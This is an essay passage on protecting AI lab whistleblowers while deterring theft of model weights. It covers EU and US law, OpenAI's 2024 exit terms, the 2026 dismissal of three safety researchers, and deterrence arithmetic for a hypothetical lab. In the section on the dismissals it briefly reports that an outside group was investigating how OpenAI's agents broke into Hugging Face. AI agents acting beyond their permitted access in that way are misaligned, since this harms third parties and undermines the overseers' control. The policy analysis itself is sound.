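The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Organisations with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. People can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. If a worker reports a breach and then suffers a penalty, the employer has to prove that the penalty had another justification. Since August 2026 these protections have applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. They cover only breaches of EU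 law, so they may not protect someone who reports a danger that the law doesn't address. The EU's trade secrets directive makes an exception for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the general public interest.

No US federal law gives AI employees comparable protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that he tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and that it was still pending on 5 November. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, substantial dangers to the public, or security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. An employee who warned that a lab guarded its weights badly would therefore have a legal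 defence against retaliation. Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026) lists remedies that include reinstatement and double back pay.

In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress was still negotiating that bill at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If neither measure passes before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

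### OpenAI's 2024 exit terms

A company can use the financial penalties that deter theft to discourage criticism too, as the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit terms showed. Departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or risk losing equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher with nearly $2 million in vested equity, refused to sign (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

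OpenAI removed the terms after press coverage in May 2024 and released most former employees from the promises they had made. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Kokotajlo kept his equity, but the threat may have led others to sign and stay silent.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter against broad confidentiality agreements. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them weren't illegal. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024).

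The episode is a warning for any lab that defers pay so that employees who steal weights would forfeit it. The lab should write the grant so that it can cancel the shares only for a short list of acts, such as unauthorised copying of weights, and state that it can never cancel them because an employee criticised the company.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. The dispute concerns sensitive information and contact with outside researchers. Nobody has publicly accused them of taking model weights.

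*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, traces the investigation to a news story of 1 September. The story claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. While looking for the source, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers a week later.

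OpenAI says the researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company said it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that it tolerates good-faith mistakes. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company later referred to a "pattern of misconduct". OpenAI has not published the details.

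The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an outside group investigating how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal he sent. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to reporters.

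Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish without revealing secrets or personal information, but unless other employees see it, they can't tell which acts led to the dismissals. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and the company said it agreed with their letter's recommendations.

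On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Such a promise would need careful wording because some safety concerns may also involve trade secrets. For example, a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read is a safety concern, but it may also be one of the company's most valuable secrets. Neither section 1833(b) nor SB 53 clearly protects an employee who discusses such a design with an independent researcher.

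### Narrow offences and graduated penalties

A lab can make this boundary clearer by listing what staff may share and with whom. Anthropic recently gave METR's staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures. That rule is easier to follow than a general instruction to protect sensitive information. METR might need some of the excluded details, so a lab could let a few named reviewers see them on its premises.

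The harshest penalties should apply only to deliberate acts that put the weights outside the lab's control. Smaller breaches should carry smaller penalties, so that someone who has committed one still has a reason not to commit the worst act. George Stigler called this "marginal deterrence" in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970).

If an engineer at the hypothetical lab already faces the full $12 million penalty for copying the weights to an unapproved internal machine, selling the copy for $4 million would add nothing to the expected penalty. The employee who has already sold one restricted document is in the same position.

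For the engineer to stop at the shortcut, selling must add at least $4 million to the expected penalty. If *f* is the penalty for the shortcut, and both acts carry the same chance of a sanction, this requires

0.336 × ($12 million − *f*) ≥ $4 million,

so *f* can be at most about $95,000. It must also be at least the $15,000 or so needed to deter a shortcut worth $5,000. A lost bonus of $50,000 satisfies both conditions. The range is narrow because the hypothetical lab's threat barely deters theft in the first place. With more audits, the lab could punish the shortcut more severely and still leave a reason not to sell.

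The same reasoning applies to whistleblowers. An employee determined to act on a safety concern can either send a memo to a regulator or publish the weights. If both would lead to dismissal and a lawsuit, the employee has less reason to choose the memo. Protecting employees who report to a regulator gives them a safer alternative to leaking the weights.

### Review and appeal

A lab can protect its weights during an investigation without punishing the suspect. It can suspend the person's access immediately, keep paying them in full, and restore access if they turn out to be innocent. If the hypothetical lab checked everyone once a year with its 1 per cent false-alarm test, there would be fewer than three alerts a year. Suspending each person for two weeks would cost roughly $100,000 in total if each earns $1 million a year.

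Before imposing a larger penalty, the lab should give the employee a written account of the alleged act and the rule it broke, and a chance to reply. A manager whom the employee has criticised should not help decide the case. If the evidence contains secrets, an outside arbitrator can examine it under a duty of confidentiality.

An appeal can protect innocent people without weakening deterrence much. Suppose the hypothetical lab wrongly sanctions 1 per cent of honest staff each year, and an appeal panel clears half of them. The panel strengthens deterrence as long as it clears fewer than about 1.5 per cent of thieves. If it clears 5 per cent of them, the lab needs 128 audits a year instead of 123 to deter theft. The extra audits cost $250,000, while honest staff's expected losses fall by nearly $12 million. This assumes that the panel restores everything the innocent person lost, including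 their reputation, which may be impossible once the lab has announced a dismissal.

### Channels for reporting danger

A lab could keep whistleblowers' reports away from the people they accuse by offering a lawyer paid by the board, a direct route to the regulator, and an anonymous form on a system that its security team doesn't monitor. Otherwise, the logs used to catch thieves could also expose a whistleblower, for example by showing who read a safety report the day before a regulator asked about it. The lab can also limit auditors to records of access to the weights, and require the arbitrator's approval before they search messages or personal devices.

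No reporting channel should accept weights, so that a thief can't pass off a transfer as whistleblowing. A whistleblower who thinks the weights themselves are evidence can ask the regulator to make the lab preserve them.

A guilty employee might still file a safety complaint to make dismissal look like retaliation. If the fear of lawsuits cut the hypothetical lab's chance of punishing a detected thief from 0.8 to 0.7, then, ignoring wrongful sanctions, the lab would need 137 audits instead of 120 to deter theft, at an extra cost of $850,000 a year. That is a modest price for learning about dangers that managers have missed or hidden. Dated records of when the investigation began and when the complaint was filed would help an arbitrator recognise a complaint made only for protection.

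### Leniency for people who come forward

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell model a policy under which offenders who report themselves pay a guaranteed penalty slightly below the average penalty they would expect if they stayed silent. Offenders therefore prefer to report, and the policy deters the offence almost exactly as well as before. The authorities save the cost of finding them, and cautious offenders avoid the risk of a much larger penalty.

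At the hypothetical lab, a thief who has been paid $4 million and stays silent expects a penalty of $4.032 million. The lab could offer to impose no further penalty on a thief who hands over the $4 million and the only stolen copy of the weights before delivering it. Confessing would then cost the thief $4 million, slightly less than staying silent, and the thief would gain nothing from the theft. A confession at this stage is far more valuable than a later punishment because it may prevent the loss of the weights.

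An offer of leniency for confessing has to expire before the thief learns of an audit. Otherwise an employee could steal the weights, wait, and confess only if selected for an audit. With an audit rate of 60 per cent, that employee would keep the $4 million from the theft 40 per cent of the time and lose nothing otherwise, for an average profit of $1.6 million. A lab can't promise immunity from prosecution, but it can promise not to take away a person's job or stock, and it can agree with prosecutors in advance on how they will treat early confessions.

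People who report an approach from a recruiter should face no penalty, even if they have already accepted a dinner or written a harmless paper for money. Suppose that a recruiter contacts the hypothetical lab's staff one at a time, that 1 per cent would accept, and that the first report lets the lab stop the recruiter. If 10 per cent of the people contacted would report the approach, the chance that someone accepts before anyone reports is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 9 per cent. If half would report, the chance is about 2 per cent. If fear of the security team cuts reporting to 1 per cent, the chance rises to 50 per cent.
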